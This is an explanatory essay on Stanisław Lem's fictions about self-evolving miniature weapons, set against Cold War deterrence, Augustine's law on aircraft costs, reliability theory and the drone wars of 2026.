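# Stanisław Lem on Self-Evolving Weapons and the Arms Race Moved to the Moon

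## The two works and the Cold War behind them

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961). In the first half of the 1980s he wrote two linked fictions about the future of war. "The Upside-Down Evolution" is a review of an imaginary military history published in 2105. *Peace on Earth* is a novel in which the nations of the world disarm by sending their arms race to the Moon. In both works, human soldiers disappear from the fighting, and machines then take over the design of the weapons as well. The English translations call this "unhumanization".

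The shorter work is named for its main idea. Life on Earth began with microscopic organisms and only later produced large ones. Lem's weapons develop in the opposite order, from missiles and aircraft carriers down to swarms of machines the size of insects or smaller. His argument starts from facts that any newspaper reader of 1983 knew, such as the nuclear stalemate and the price of a fighter plane.

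### A Polish writer between the blocs

Lem grew up in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine, as the son of a wealthy laryngologist. According to the chronology on his official website, Lem.pl, he studied medicine there in 1940–41, worked as a mechanic's helper and welder for a German firm during the Nazi occupation, and moved with his family to Kraków in 1945. His family was Jewish, so he was in constant danger during the occupation. In Kraków he discovered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, quotes Lem's recollection that he learned English by working through Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the founding book of the field, with a dictionary. Wiener looked for the same control mechanisms in calculating machines and nervous systems, and Lem's later comparison of soldiers with wasps probably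 owes a good deal to him. The microbe that grows computer circuits in "The Upside-Down Evolution" is named after Wiener.

By 1981 Lem was famous in both halves of Europe. On 13 December 1981 General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland to crush Solidarity, the independent trade-union movement, and Lem decided to leave. *Vom Kakanischen in Berlin zum ‚Österreichischen Staatspreis‘* (Ebel and Kiefer 2022) describes how he did it. His agent, Wolfgang Thadewald, helped him convince the Polish authorities that he had urgent film work in West Berlin, and his West German publisher, Siegfried Unseld of Suhrkamp, found him a fellowship there at the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study. In 1983 another guest at the institute, Wolfgang Kraus, who ran the Austrian Society for Literature, wrote the official invitation that the family needed for a long stay in Vienna. Lem did not want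 to emigrate for good, but in April 1983 he told Unseld that he could neither stay neutral towards Poland's new rulers nor come to terms with them. He lived in Vienna, in neutral Austria, until he returned to Poland in 1988.

### Publication

Both works reached readers in translation before they came out in Polish. In *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, a long written interview (Csicsery-Ronay, 1986), Lem complained that Polish printers took two or three years to produce an edition. Suhrkamp published the mock review as a small separate book in 1983. In Polish and English it is one of a set of three mock reviews, with "One Human Minute" and "The World as Cataclysm".

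| Language | "The Upside-Down Evolution" | *Peace on Earth* |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | – | 1985, Brombergs |
| German | 1983, Suhrkamp, translator Edda Werfel | 1986, Insel, and in East Berlin as *Der Flop*, Volk und Welt; translator Hubert Schumann |
| Polish | 1986, in *Biblioteka XXI wieku* ("Library of the 21st Century") | 1987, Wydawnictwo Literackie, as *Pokój na Ziemi* |
| English | 1986, Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, in *One Human Minute*, translator Catherine S. Leach | 1994, Harcourt Brace, translators Elinor Ford with Michael Kandel |

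Reference works date the novel to 1985, 1986 or 1987, and each year corresponds to a real edition. Lem finished the book earlier, as the bibliographic database entry Author Wars' *Pokój na Ziemi* records May 1984 as the date on the text. The first edition was the Swedish translation of 1985. The Polish original followed in 1987, the year given by Lem.pl and the University of Warsaw's library record for *Pokój na ziemi*. The Polish volume may have caused some of the confusion, because its publisher's note gives June 1986 as the end of printing. The print run was a little over 100,000 copies.

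There is a similar but smaller discrepancy in the dating of the novel's English edition. Hajduk-Gawron's (2006) *Bibliografia tłumaczeń twórczości Stanisława Lema*, a bibliography of translations of Lem's work and the source for most of the translators named above, lists a copyright date of 1992. The copyright page of the first edition, as transcribed in Author Wars' *Peace on Earth*, gives 1994 for the translation.

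### A secret that is safe in print

Lem had been reviewing imaginary books since *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971). He told Csicsery-Ronay that he found some scientific subjects hard to turn into stories, and that this pushed him away from ordinary plots and towards very short fictions. A mock review suits such subjects because it can cover a century of military history in a few dozen pages, without characters or scenes, and stop wherever the reviewer likes.

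The form also gives Lem an advantage over a forecaster. His narrator lives in the twentieth century but has read a history of the twenty-first, so he can report as settled fact what anybody else writing in 1983 would have had to argue for. His remark that experts of 2040 wondered at the blindness of their predecessors, for example, is a prediction presented as history. Such claims are worth examining one at a time, because some rest on serious reasoning and others only on a confident tone.

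Lem's mock review, also titled *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* (1983), opens with a joke about this situation. A certain Dr. R.G. lent the narrator several volumes of twenty-first-century military history, took them back, apparently burned them, and died. The narrator now knows things that could get him killed. If he keeps quiet, the knowledge is no use to him. If he writes it down and locks the manuscript in a bank vault, he will never know whether a thief has read it. He decides to publish it all as science fiction, reasoning that nobody will pick out a true revelation among the stupidities of the genre, just as nobody can see a diamond on a heap of broken glass.

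Lem says he has already run a test. In his novel *His Master's Voice*, which he dates to 1967, he slipped in a doctrine of "indirect economic attrition" with the motto "The thin starve before the fat lose weight." By his account, the United States publicly adopted the same doctrine in 1980, and no reader noticed the match. He concludes that he can confess the trick too, since nobody takes a printed confession seriously either.

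The novel and the passage are real, which makes the joke sharper, though Lem.pl lists the book under 1968. The passage is weak evidence of foresight, because the idea that a rich country can outlast a poor one in a spending contest is old, and Lem does not name the American official who is supposed to have announced it. The joke is also aimed at Polish critics, who had treated Lem for two decades as a writer of adventure stories for the young. He resented this, and here he uses their contempt for the genre as cover.

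### What happens in the two works

After the joke, the narrator summarises the first two of the imaginary history's three volumes. The nuclear powers build increasingly fast and complicated weapons until nobody can test the whole system or rely on it. Each new plane or tank costs far more than the last, while computing becomes almost free. Armies replace their soldiers with tiny machines that behave by instinct, like insects, and have nothing like a human mind. Eventually other machines design and test these fighters. Officers lose their profession, and governments come to depend on computers they cannot check. States begin secretly harming each other with droughts and cattle plagues that could just as easily be natural, and the difference between war and peace fades.

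Lem wrote this before most of the current vocabulary existed, so two terms need defining. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lem's first example is a missile of the 1990s that looks for its own target after launch. Many real "fire and forget" missiles do not meet the definition, because they only steer themselves towards a target that a person has already chosen. A drone swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another, whereas ordinary drones each have an operator. Lem's mass armies of machine insects go far beyond any such swarm, but they rest on the same principle that the group does the fighting and each unit matters little.

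The hero of *Peace on Earth* is Ijon Tichy, the space traveller who narrates many of Lem's comic stories. The great powers have signed a treaty that moves all weapons development to the Moon, where each state's automatic systems go on inventing and competing, and nobody on Earth is allowed to observe them. This brings peace, but also worry about what the weapons have turned into, so the Lunar Agency, which runs the scheme, sends Tichy to find out. On the Moon a narrow beam cuts the connection between the two halves of his brain. He comes home with a left half that talks and reasons much as before and a right half that cannot read, has its own ideas about how to treat women, and tries to communicate in Morse code. The right half may also know what he saw. Several parties want that knowledge, including his employers, and Tichy spends much of the book hiding from them while he tries to recover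 it.

The novel includes a shortened version of the mock review, in places almost sentence for sentence. Tichy comes home to an envelope containing a book, *The Unhumanization of Weapon Systems in the Twenty-first Century*, with the alternative title *Upside-down Evolution*, and reads it. The author is now a man called Meslant. The motto is a German couplet about an army that has died of fear and need, signed by Eugen von Wahnzenstein, whose name contains the German word for madness, *Wahn*. Some numbers also differ. In the review, a superpower will be able to afford twenty to twenty-five new planes over eighty years; in the novel, it is eighteen to twenty-two over seventy. Lem evidently did not care about the exact figures, and they are best read as illustrations of a trend.

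The end of the mock review is also connected to *Peace on Earth*, though more loosely. It says that at the end of the twenty-first century the world powers were forced into a new type of agreement. The narrator declines to describe the agreement, adding only that the Earth thereby escaped one technological trap and stepped into another. He does not mention the Moon, but the novel's treaty fits the description closely, and the novel reads naturally as the sequel he half promises.

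Lem had already written about swarms of small machines. In *The Invincible* (1964), a cloud of micro-automata destroys the contents of living creatures' brains, according to the Polish cultural website Culture.pl.

### Deterrence, Star Wars and arming the enemy to death

Both works assume that the reader lives under nuclear deterrence, in which each side prevents an attack by threatening retaliation that the enemy could not bear. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had called war a continuation of politics by other means. Lem writes that after the atom bomb, the threat of an attack could serve the same purpose as the attack itself. When each side deters the other in this way, the situation is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. It depends on the "second strike", a country's ability to hit back in force after being attacked first. If both sides have that ability, neither gains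 anything by shooting first.

The balance holds only as long as each side's retaliatory weapons survive, so much of the arms race in Lem's account is a contest between protecting those weapons and finding ways to destroy them. One side puts its missiles in hardened silos, and the other makes its missiles accurate enough to break the silos. Submarines hide in the ocean, and navies learn to find them. Lem calls this the old law of sword and shield. It would have been sensible to preserve the equality under international supervision, but in his account negotiators repeatedly fail to do so, partly because each side builds whatever it can, assuming that if it doesn't, the other side will. The treaty in *Peace on Earth* seeks the same balance in an odder way, relying on ignorance instead of MAD's certainty of revenge.

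Space defence threatened to upset the arrangement. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, a research programme for shooting down missiles in flight. A country with a working shield could strike first and block the reply. The mock review describes satellites that spot missiles at launch and "killer satellites" with lasers to blind them. Since the German edition also came out in 1983, Lem may have written those pages before the speech. The connection to Star Wars is firmer for his novels of the period. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he had probably gone back to writing novels because of the growing hostility between East and West, the growing reality of Star Wars and his own dilemmas as a Pole, though he called this only a hypothesis about himself. He also thought that the politicians arguing over Star Wars had missed the main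 point, that no stage of technology can be frozen because each one is already turning into the next.

The other Cold War idea that Lem uses is economic. The West German press called it *den Gegner totrüsten*, to arm the enemy to death. The richer side was supposed to keep raising the cost of the arms race until the poorer side collapsed. Lem had reason to take an interest, as a citizen of a country on the poorer side. In his mock review, the cost of weapons also ruins the armies of the rich, which the idea's supporters did not intend.

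### Lem on realism and prediction

Lem described himself as a realist, although he sent his hero to the Moon to inspect evolving weapons. He told Csicsery-Ronay that he considered literature realistic if it dealt with real problems, including those humanity has yet to face. He distinguished "sound prognosticating" from mere fantasy about impossible things, such as travelling into the past to beat up one's grandfather. He admitted to being well off the mark on details but claimed to have understood "the strategic movements of civilizations" rather well.

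Lem was judging his own work, and he knew that the claim needed checking. He suggested that somebody list his published ideas and compare them with a calendar of actual scientific progress. He also said that he put ideas he thought impossible in his satires and grotesques, never in his serious novels. This gives a rough guide to the two works. He called the mock reviews entirely serious, so he presumably thought the machine insects could come about in some form. *Peace on Earth* is a Tichy story, and in those he deliberately mixed the serious with the grotesque, so it is harder to say which of its inventions he would have defended. He could also misjudge an idea, as when he thought the one behind the novel's conclusion too fantastic even for a satire and then came across it in *Newsweek* and *Scientific American*.

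### The first English reviews

Jonas (1986) reviewed *One Human Minute* warmly in the *New York Times*, under the title *Attack of the Killer Synsects*. He wrote that if Lem only wanted to mock human folly, the joke would soon wear thin, because Lem builds his own targets. For Jonas, Lem's interest in chance saved the book. On his reading, readers need the same grasp of probability and statistics that Lem asks for elsewhere in the volume to see why machine insects make better weapons than supercomputers and superbombs.

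The novel appeared in English three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the delay shaped its reception. The *New York Times* review that Lem.pl reprints called it "a belated parable of the cold war" and took 1987 to be the year Lem wrote it. The reviewer was most struck by Tichy's remark that a country needs no war to destroy itself, because the rising cost of weapons can do it, and related this to the debate at the time over who had foreseen the Soviet collapse. Kirkus Reviews' *Peace on Earth* (1994) paid more attention to the weapons and recognised them as an extension of those in *One Human Minute*. Its reviewer found the book short of emotional force and thought that Lem "doesn't so much write novels as conduct thought experiments".

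## Why the soldiers disappear: the cost and complexity of weapons

Lem gives two independent arguments for why soldiers disappear, one about the price of weapons and the other about the growing role of chance in using them.

### Two curves that cross

In "The Upside-Down Evolution" the argument about price has four premises:

1. Each generation of weapons costs many times more than the last, so even a superpower can afford fewer and fewer.
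2. Computing good enough to steer a weapon becomes almost free.
3. Young people in rich countries no longer want to fight.
4. Most of what a front-line soldier does requires no intelligence, so a cheap machine can do it.

Lem supports the first premise by comparing the price of planes with the price of cars. A plane of the First World War, made of canvas, wood and piano wire, cost about as much as a good car, and one of the Second cost as much as thirty. By the end of the century a stealth bomber costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and experts expect a plane of the year 2000 to cost a billion. Lem bases his forecast of twenty to twenty-five planes in eighty years on this trend. In *Peace on Earth* the wartime plane costs twenty cars, and by the end of the century the price is "six hundred times more", which could mean 600 cars or 12,000. By contrast, the circuits that Lem's engineered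 microbe produces get cheaper. They are smaller than a fly's eggs, and after four years of mass production a handful costs no more than a handful of corn.

The two versions differ most on the unwillingness to fight. In the essay, Lem mentions only in passing that men of draft age laugh at Horace's line about how sweet it is to die for one's country. In the novel, Meslant starts from this unwillingness and blames prosperity and cowardice for the whole development. The essay's argument depends on this premise more than the brief mention suggests, because a state with expensive planes and cheap computers could still conscript a million people and hand them rifles.

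Lem writes that unhumanization came from the point where the two curves crossed. The crossing alone explains little, because a computer that costs as much as corn doesn't make the engine, the fuel or the airframe any cheaper. Lem supplies the missing step a little later in the essay. Engineers had fitted every weapon to the human body, he says, and once nobody sits inside, the weapon can shrink. His armies are slow to see this. At first they put computers into ordinary tanks and guns, much as the first car makers put an engine into a carriage and took off the harness. So most of the saving comes from making weapons small, which the cheap circuits make possible. The argument then depends on whether weapons without people in them are cheap, and whether they stay cheap.

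### Augustine's law

Lem does not say who worked out that a superpower could afford so few planes, but Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive and former Under Secretary of the Army, had published a very similar calculation in 1979. He plotted the price of US military aircraft since 1910 and found that it had risen about fourfold every decade. He concluded that in 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one aircraft. The Air Force and the Navy would share it, three and a half days a week each, and the Marines would have it for the extra day in leap years.

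The date follows from two growth rates, which Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, read off the original charts. Augustine's aircraft prices grow by 15 per cent a year and his defence budget by 2.5 per cent. By 2019 these rates give a plane costing $6.24 billion and a budget of $351 billion. The two are equal after *t* more years, where

6.24 × 1.15^t = 351 × 1.025^t, so t = ln(351/6.24) / ln(1.15/1.025) ≈ 35,

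which gives 2054. Lem's thirty cars fit this trend surprisingly well. A plane whose price quadruples every decade costs thirty-two times as much after twenty-five years, roughly the time between the two wars. (Augustine counted in dollars and Lem in cars, so the match is only rough.)

Lem's total of twenty-five planes is harder to reproduce. At a billion dollars each, they would cost $25 billion, which is not much for a superpower over eighty years. Even if the price starts at a billion and rises by 15 per cent a year, a state that spends $10 billion a year on planes gets about seventy-five, nearly all of them in the first two decades. The United States did come close to Lem's number with its B-2 stealth bomber. It planned 132 and built 21, partly because of the price and partly because the Cold War ended.

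The trend has weakened for fighters. Johnstone compared 23 American types that entered service between 1949 and 2016, using the price of the hundredth plane of each type so that long production runs would not distort the result. The cost per pound of aircraft, after inflation, rose by 4.4 per cent a year over seventy years, so Augustine was right that fighters keep getting more expensive. But he projected far too steep a rise, as a fighter actually cost about $146 million in 2019. Johnstone puts the growth since 1980 at around 4 per cent a year, which he describes once as a nominal rate and once as a rate after inflation. Only the nominal reading fits his comparison with Augustine, who did not correct for inflation.

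*Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, presents the law as still in force and quotes Augustine's 2010 remark that "nothing has changed". But it puts the average price of the F-35, the newest American fighter, at $140 million, which is close to Johnstone's figure and far from Augustine's line. Lockheed Martin had built more than 1,400 F-35s by November 2026, but the fleets are still shrinking. According to CSIS, the Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in the 2025 fiscal year, 72 per cent fewer than in 1985.

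What the extra money buys also matters for Lem's argument. Augustine thought that aircraft prices rose simply with time. Johnstone found that they closely followed a score for payload, range, speed and other abilities, at least up to the fourth generation of jets, where the scores end. By that measure, one fourth-generation fighter did the work of five early ones. A country that buys a fifth as many planes may then be no weaker, and it has no special reason to replace its pilots. But CSIS objects that cars and computer chips also improved enormously, while their prices barely rose. It suspects that weapons prices rise because of how the Pentagon buys them, for example from a small number of large manufacturers and under contracts that cover whatever the maker spends.

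If that diagnosis is right, removing the pilot won't solve the problem. The US Air Force wants to buy thousands of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. CSIS gives the official estimate as $25–30 million each, about a tenth of the $300 million expected for a new crewed fighter. That large saving supports Lem. But the programme grew out of an earlier one that aimed at $3 million per drone, so the target rose about tenfold in eight years. Lem's synsects stay cheap partly because he never describes how the military would buy them.

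Lem treats delay as a related but separate problem. Engineers design new weapons faster than factories can build them, so a weapon can be out of date before an army receives it. To keep up, planners would have to look a quarter of a century ahead instead of eight or twelve years, and nobody can predict inventions that far off. The twelve-year figure came from real weapons procurement. *Bending the Technology-Cost Curve*, a 1983 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the United States took nearly twelve years on average to bring a weapon into service. Johnstone found that development took substantially longer for the fighters introduced after 1990.

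### A million parts

Lem's argument about chance concerns the nuclear forces of the superpowers. Each side had missiles, submarines, aircraft and satellites, and success in war required all of them to work together on time. Lem claims that any complex system is prone to breakdown in proportion to the number of its parts, so every improvement that adds parts also makes the outcome depend more on chance. He gives the example of a system of a million elements, each of which fails one time in a million, and writes that its breakdown is "certain".

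That is an overstatement. Each part works with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶. If the parts fail independently of each other, the probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

So the system has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Lem has mistaken the average number of failures, which is exactly one, for a guarantee of one. The slip doesn't damage his argument much, because the probability passes 99 per cent with five million parts, or after five uses of the same machine. His use of the word "breakdown" matters more, because it implies that one failed part is enough to stop the whole system.

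Lem knows that complex systems need not be unreliable. Animals consist of trillions of parts and cope with constant failures because they repair themselves, carry spare organs such as a second kidney, and do not run everything from a single control centre. He says experts call this "the construction of reliable systems out of unreliable components". The phrase is very close to the title of lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1952 and published in 1956, "Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components".

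Von Neumann's simplest device is a majority vote. Three copies of a machine do the same calculation, each with probability *p* of a wrong answer, and the system accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. The vote goes wrong only if two or three copies are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If *p* is 1 per cent, the vote fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. But the component that counts the votes can also fail, so the result is never more reliable than that counter, however good the copies are. If the counters fail more often than one time in six, errors build up from step to step until the output is no more reliable than a coin toss.

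His solution was to carry every signal, including the final answer, on a bundle of wires. A signal counts as "yes" if nearly all the wires carry a pulse and "no" if hardly any do. After each step, further components combine the wires at random and correct stray errors by majority vote. Large enough bundles can make the risk of a wrong answer as small as one likes, but even fairly good components need bundles of thousands of wires.

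Lem turns the same idea into political satire. The space shuttle had several computers doing the same work, so a ship bound for a distant planet might need fifty, and they would have to vote whenever they disagreed. The result is "engineering parliamentarianism", with all the contradictory views and plans of a democracy. Voting works well when computers break down independently, because the working ones outvote the faulty ones, but it fails when they all have the same mistake in their program. The shuttle's designers guarded against this with a fifth computer that ran separately written software. In April 1981 a timing mismatch between that computer and the other four delayed *Columbia*'s first launch by two days.

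### Too fast to correct and too big to test

Redundancy helps little if there is no time to use it. In older wars, Lem argues, a commander who made a mistake could still retreat or send in reserves. He cannot do so when a billionth of a second decides the outcome, and "lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes". Lem adds that such systems come up against Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the limit that quantum physics sets on exact measurement. The principle adds little to his argument, because over a billionth of a second it implies an uncertainty in energy tens of thousands of times smaller than the ordinary heat noise in a circuit at room temperature. Chance does affect very fast electronics, but heat and manufacturing flaws introduce it well before the uncertainty principle matters.

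His point about testing is stronger. Engineers find a machine's weak parts through trial runs, but nobody can hold a trial run of a nuclear war. Exercises and simulations leave out whatever their designers didn't think of, which is what a test should find.

In 1984, a year after the German edition of Lem's essay, the American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents*, which explains more fully why such systems fail. Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and looked for two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that operators neither planned nor can easily see. Tight coupling means that each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. In a system with both, several small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw.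 Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the structure of the system, and warned that extra safety devices can cause them by adding new interactions.

Lem judges complexity by the number of parts. Perrow's approach of looking at how the parts are connected is better, because a warehouse with a million light bulbs has many parts, but a broken bulb doesn't break the others. Their views are most similar on control. Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central command, and that no organisation can manage both at once. Lem's experts of the future reject both "totalitarian centralism" and "democratic pluralism" and recommend the compromise they find in living bodies. Perrow himself advised giving up nuclear weapons.

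Other researchers answered Perrow with examples such as aircraft-carrier crews, who run dangerous and complex systems for years with few disasters. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the number of close calls he found supported Perrow. In June 1980, for example, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no missiles, and called off the alert. They had several minutes to do this, but Lem's concern is with weapons that would leave no time to check.

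This shows that it is bad to depend on a few huge, intricate weapons, but it doesn't prove that people must leave the army. The same conclusion also leads Lem to the microarmy. If an atomic strike tears a hole in a cloud of synsects, the cloud closes up again, because no single unit matters, much as no single wire matters in von Neumann's bundle. But Lem also describes the microarmy as far more complex than a beehive, so complex that no general could understand it, and Perrow thought such complexity made accidents normal.

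### What weapons cost in 2026

Two recent wars make it possible to check Lem's prices. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war with Iran. Both Russia and Iran rely heavily on the Shahed, a small Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies to its target and explodes. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* collects official and think-tank estimates from the Iran war. The table below lists them with the aircraft prices from CSIS. The last column converts the prices to cars, as Lem did, at $40,000 each.

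| Weapon | Price | Cars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned crewed US fighter | $300 million | 7,500 | CSIS |
| F-35 fighter | $140 million | 3,500 | CSIS |
| Drone to accompany fighters | $25–30 million | 625–750 | CSIS |
| SM-3 naval interceptor missile | $28 million | 700 | El Cronista |
| THAAD high-altitude interceptor missile | $12 million | 300 | El Cronista |
| Patriot interceptor missile | $4 million | 100 | El Cronista |
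| Iranian Shahed drone | $20,000–50,000 | about 1 | El Cronista |

The cheapest long-range attack aircraft now costs about as much as a car, as Lem's canvas biplane did. Crewed fighters have meanwhile kept getting more expensive, so both trends in his essay are happening at once. Cheap drones are also available in numbers no air force could match with planes. Russia launched 6,462 Shahed-type drones in March 2026 and was building more than 170 a day, according to Siegel in *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies*. At the $80,000 she gives for the Russian version, a month of attacks cost less than four F-35s.

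Defending against such numbers with large missiles is very expensive. Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026) reported that Iran had fired more than 1,475 drones and 260 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf by mid-March. UNIAN's *ПВО нового поколения* ("New-generation air defence") relays an estimate that American and Gulf batteries fired 943 Patriots in the first four days. The manufacturer had built only about 600 of the current type in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *$20,000 drones vs $4 million air-defense*. War on the Rocks cites an analysis that the United States had used nearly half its Patriots by April. In August, Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported that Ukraine was urgently seeking Patriots to defend against Russian ballistic missiles while some European countries held on to theirs.

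Sources disagree about how often defenders used a missile worth a hundred cars against a drone worth one. El Cronista reports that Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that defenders generally kept Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles and used helicopters, planes and short-range weapons against drones. Even American forces, though, often used air-to-air missiles that cost up to $1 million, so the defenders usually paid more per shot than the attackers. In *Peace on Earth*, Meslant remarks that a warhead shouldn't cost much more than its target, and that nobody sends a destroyer after leeches. But the defender of an airport may reasonably spend more than the drone is worth, because an interceptor also saves whatever the drone would have hit.

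Ukraine first used Patriots against Shaheds, then moved to cheaper defences, starting with guns and jamming and later adding small drones that hunt other drones. UNIAN quotes a Ukrainian analyst who puts the cost of these drones at $3,000–5,000, about a tenth of a Shahed's, and an officer who says that drones now make 70 per cent of all interceptions. Defence has again become cheaper than attack. Russia has responded by fitting some of its drones with artificial intelligence to resist jamming, or with missiles. These additions raise the cost of the Russian version, which already costs more than most estimates for the Iranian original. Drones, like fighter aircraft, seem to be getting more expensive because each side wants them to do more.

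Expensive crewed aircraft also made some of the war cheaper. After the first days over Iran, American planes had destroyed enough of the air defences to fly close to their targets. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, written during the ceasefire that lasted from April to July, compares a guided bomb at $100,000 with a Tomahawk cruise missile at $2.6 million. Both deliver the same payload with great precision, but the bomb is cheaper because a crew is willing to fly it close to the target.

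### Whether drones replaced soldiers

Drones did take over some of the danger for the United States. CSIS notes that most of the aircraft the country lost over Iran had no crew, and that commanders risk them much more readily. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* counts around two dozen lost MQ-9 Reapers, large drones that operators fly from the ground. Thirteen Americans had died by the time of the CSIS estimate, and the military had moved many people off its bases before Iranian drones and missiles hit the barracks. This fits Lem's premise that rich countries don't want to lose soldiers. But about 70,000 service members took part in the war, counting support outside the region, and crewed planes dropped most of the bombs.

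Ukraine is a harder case for Lem, because cheap drones have mattered more there than anywhere else. A spokesman for Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor, told Fox News in *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors* that Ukraine turned to small drones because it lacked anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades. On that account, drones replaced other weapons rather than soldiers. The company also says that the Sting's success rate rose from about 70 to 90 per cent, which it credits to better control stations and more experienced pilots and radar teams. These are a manufacturer's claims, but they describe a weapon that still needs skilled people on the ground. The demand for soldiers has not fallen either. In 2024, two years into the war, Ukraine lowered the age at which it drafts men from 27 to 25, and Russia ordered its armed forces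 to grow to 1.5 million active troops.

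## Artificial instinct instead of artificial intelligence

Lem's argument about prices assumes that a cheap machine can do a front-line soldier's work. He defends this assumption in "The Upside-Down Evolution", where experts of 2040 cannot understand why their predecessors struggled for so long to create artificial intelligence, when people in 97.8 per cent of jobs need no intelligence for most of what they do. These people need "a command of the situation, skill, care, and enterprise", all of which insects have.

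Lem therefore argues that engineers should have aimed at artificial instinct, built-in sequences of behaviour that lead to a programmed goal. He wanted them to study how an insect's nervous system works and use the same design for other jobs, not to build a metal wasp. Instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, which he takes as "clear proof that it is easier to produce". He adds that intelligence can even do harm in battle.

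Lem gives no source for the 97.8 per cent, and the decimal is probably a joke. His use of the word "intelligence" is a bigger problem. He assigns four abilities that people usually count as signs of intelligence to instinct, because a wasp has them too. But the wasp has them only for one job, which includes checking her burrow for damp and ants. A careful nurse may also notice something that nobody told her to look for. This difference hardly matters in work where the same few situations recur, so Lem's argument depends on how often a soldier meets a situation that the designers of his replacement did not foresee.

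### The wasp and the cricket

Lem's example is a digger wasp of the family Sphecidae. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, digs a burrow, leaves the cricket beside it, and goes in to check for damp and ants. Then she drags the cricket inside and lays an egg on it, so that the larva will have fresh meat. Lem finds all four of his virtues in this routine. He thinks the wasp may have enough nerve tissue that she could have driven a truck to a distant city or guided a transcontinental rocket, if evolution had programmed her for it.

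Philosophers and computer scientists use the same wasp as an example of stupidity. In the version they tell, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. She comes out, drags it back to the entrance, and goes in to check again. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and she never pulls the cricket straight in. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted this story in *Scientific American* in 1982, a year before the German edition of Lem's essay. He coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Lem leaves out this part of the story, which would have weakened his case, because an enemy who discovered such a loop could use it to keep a whole army of synsects busy.

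The story is also misleading, as Keijzer (2013) showed in *The Sphex story* by tracing its origin. Hofstadter got it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer whose company had helped run the American ballistic-missile programme. Wooldridge apparently took it from a popular biology book of 1931. He left out the end of the paragraph, which reports that an American wasp gave up the routine after a few rounds and dragged her prey straight in. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test in 1879, also had mixed results. Wasps from one colony repeated the routine for as long as he had patience, but those from another saw through the trick after two or three rounds. Fabre, who did not believe in evolution and thought instincts never changed, treated the clever colony as an exception.

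Later tests were just as mixed. In the largest that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought the repetition was useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. Another biologist, Walter Teschner, found that some wasps need the visit to turn round. Keijzer thinks the simple version of the story survives partly because people who think the mind is more than a machine can use it to show how far insects are from us, while people who think we are machines can use it to show how close they are.

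So a real wasp would make a better soldier than the wasp in the anecdote, but she is also harder to copy. In a study published in 2025, Jeremy Field and colleagues observed digger wasps on a heath in Surrey. According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, one mother can keep track of up to nine burrows in bare sand that may contain hundreds belonging to other females. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another wasp's burrow. Mothers feed their young in order of age, and if a larva dies, the mother lays a new egg and moves that burrow to the back of the queue. When the researchers swapped a caterpillar for a larger one, the mother waited longer before bringing more food. Mongabay's *A Mother's Day lesson from a digger wasp* (2026) concluded that she is "not simply acting on instinct in a fixed sequence". Field said that nobody yet knows how the wasps do it. Lem was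 right that insects have command of the situation, but much of that command seems to come from memory and scheduling, which he does not mention.

### Robots that react

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also decided that artificial intelligence research had been wrong to start with reasoning. Programs of the time usually built a model of the world, reasoned about it, and then acted. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) describes robots that have no such model and make no plans. Layers of simple behaviours connect their sensors directly to their motors. The lowest layer might keep a robot from bumping into things, and the next might make it wander. A higher layer can override a lower one when its own sensors trigger it. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

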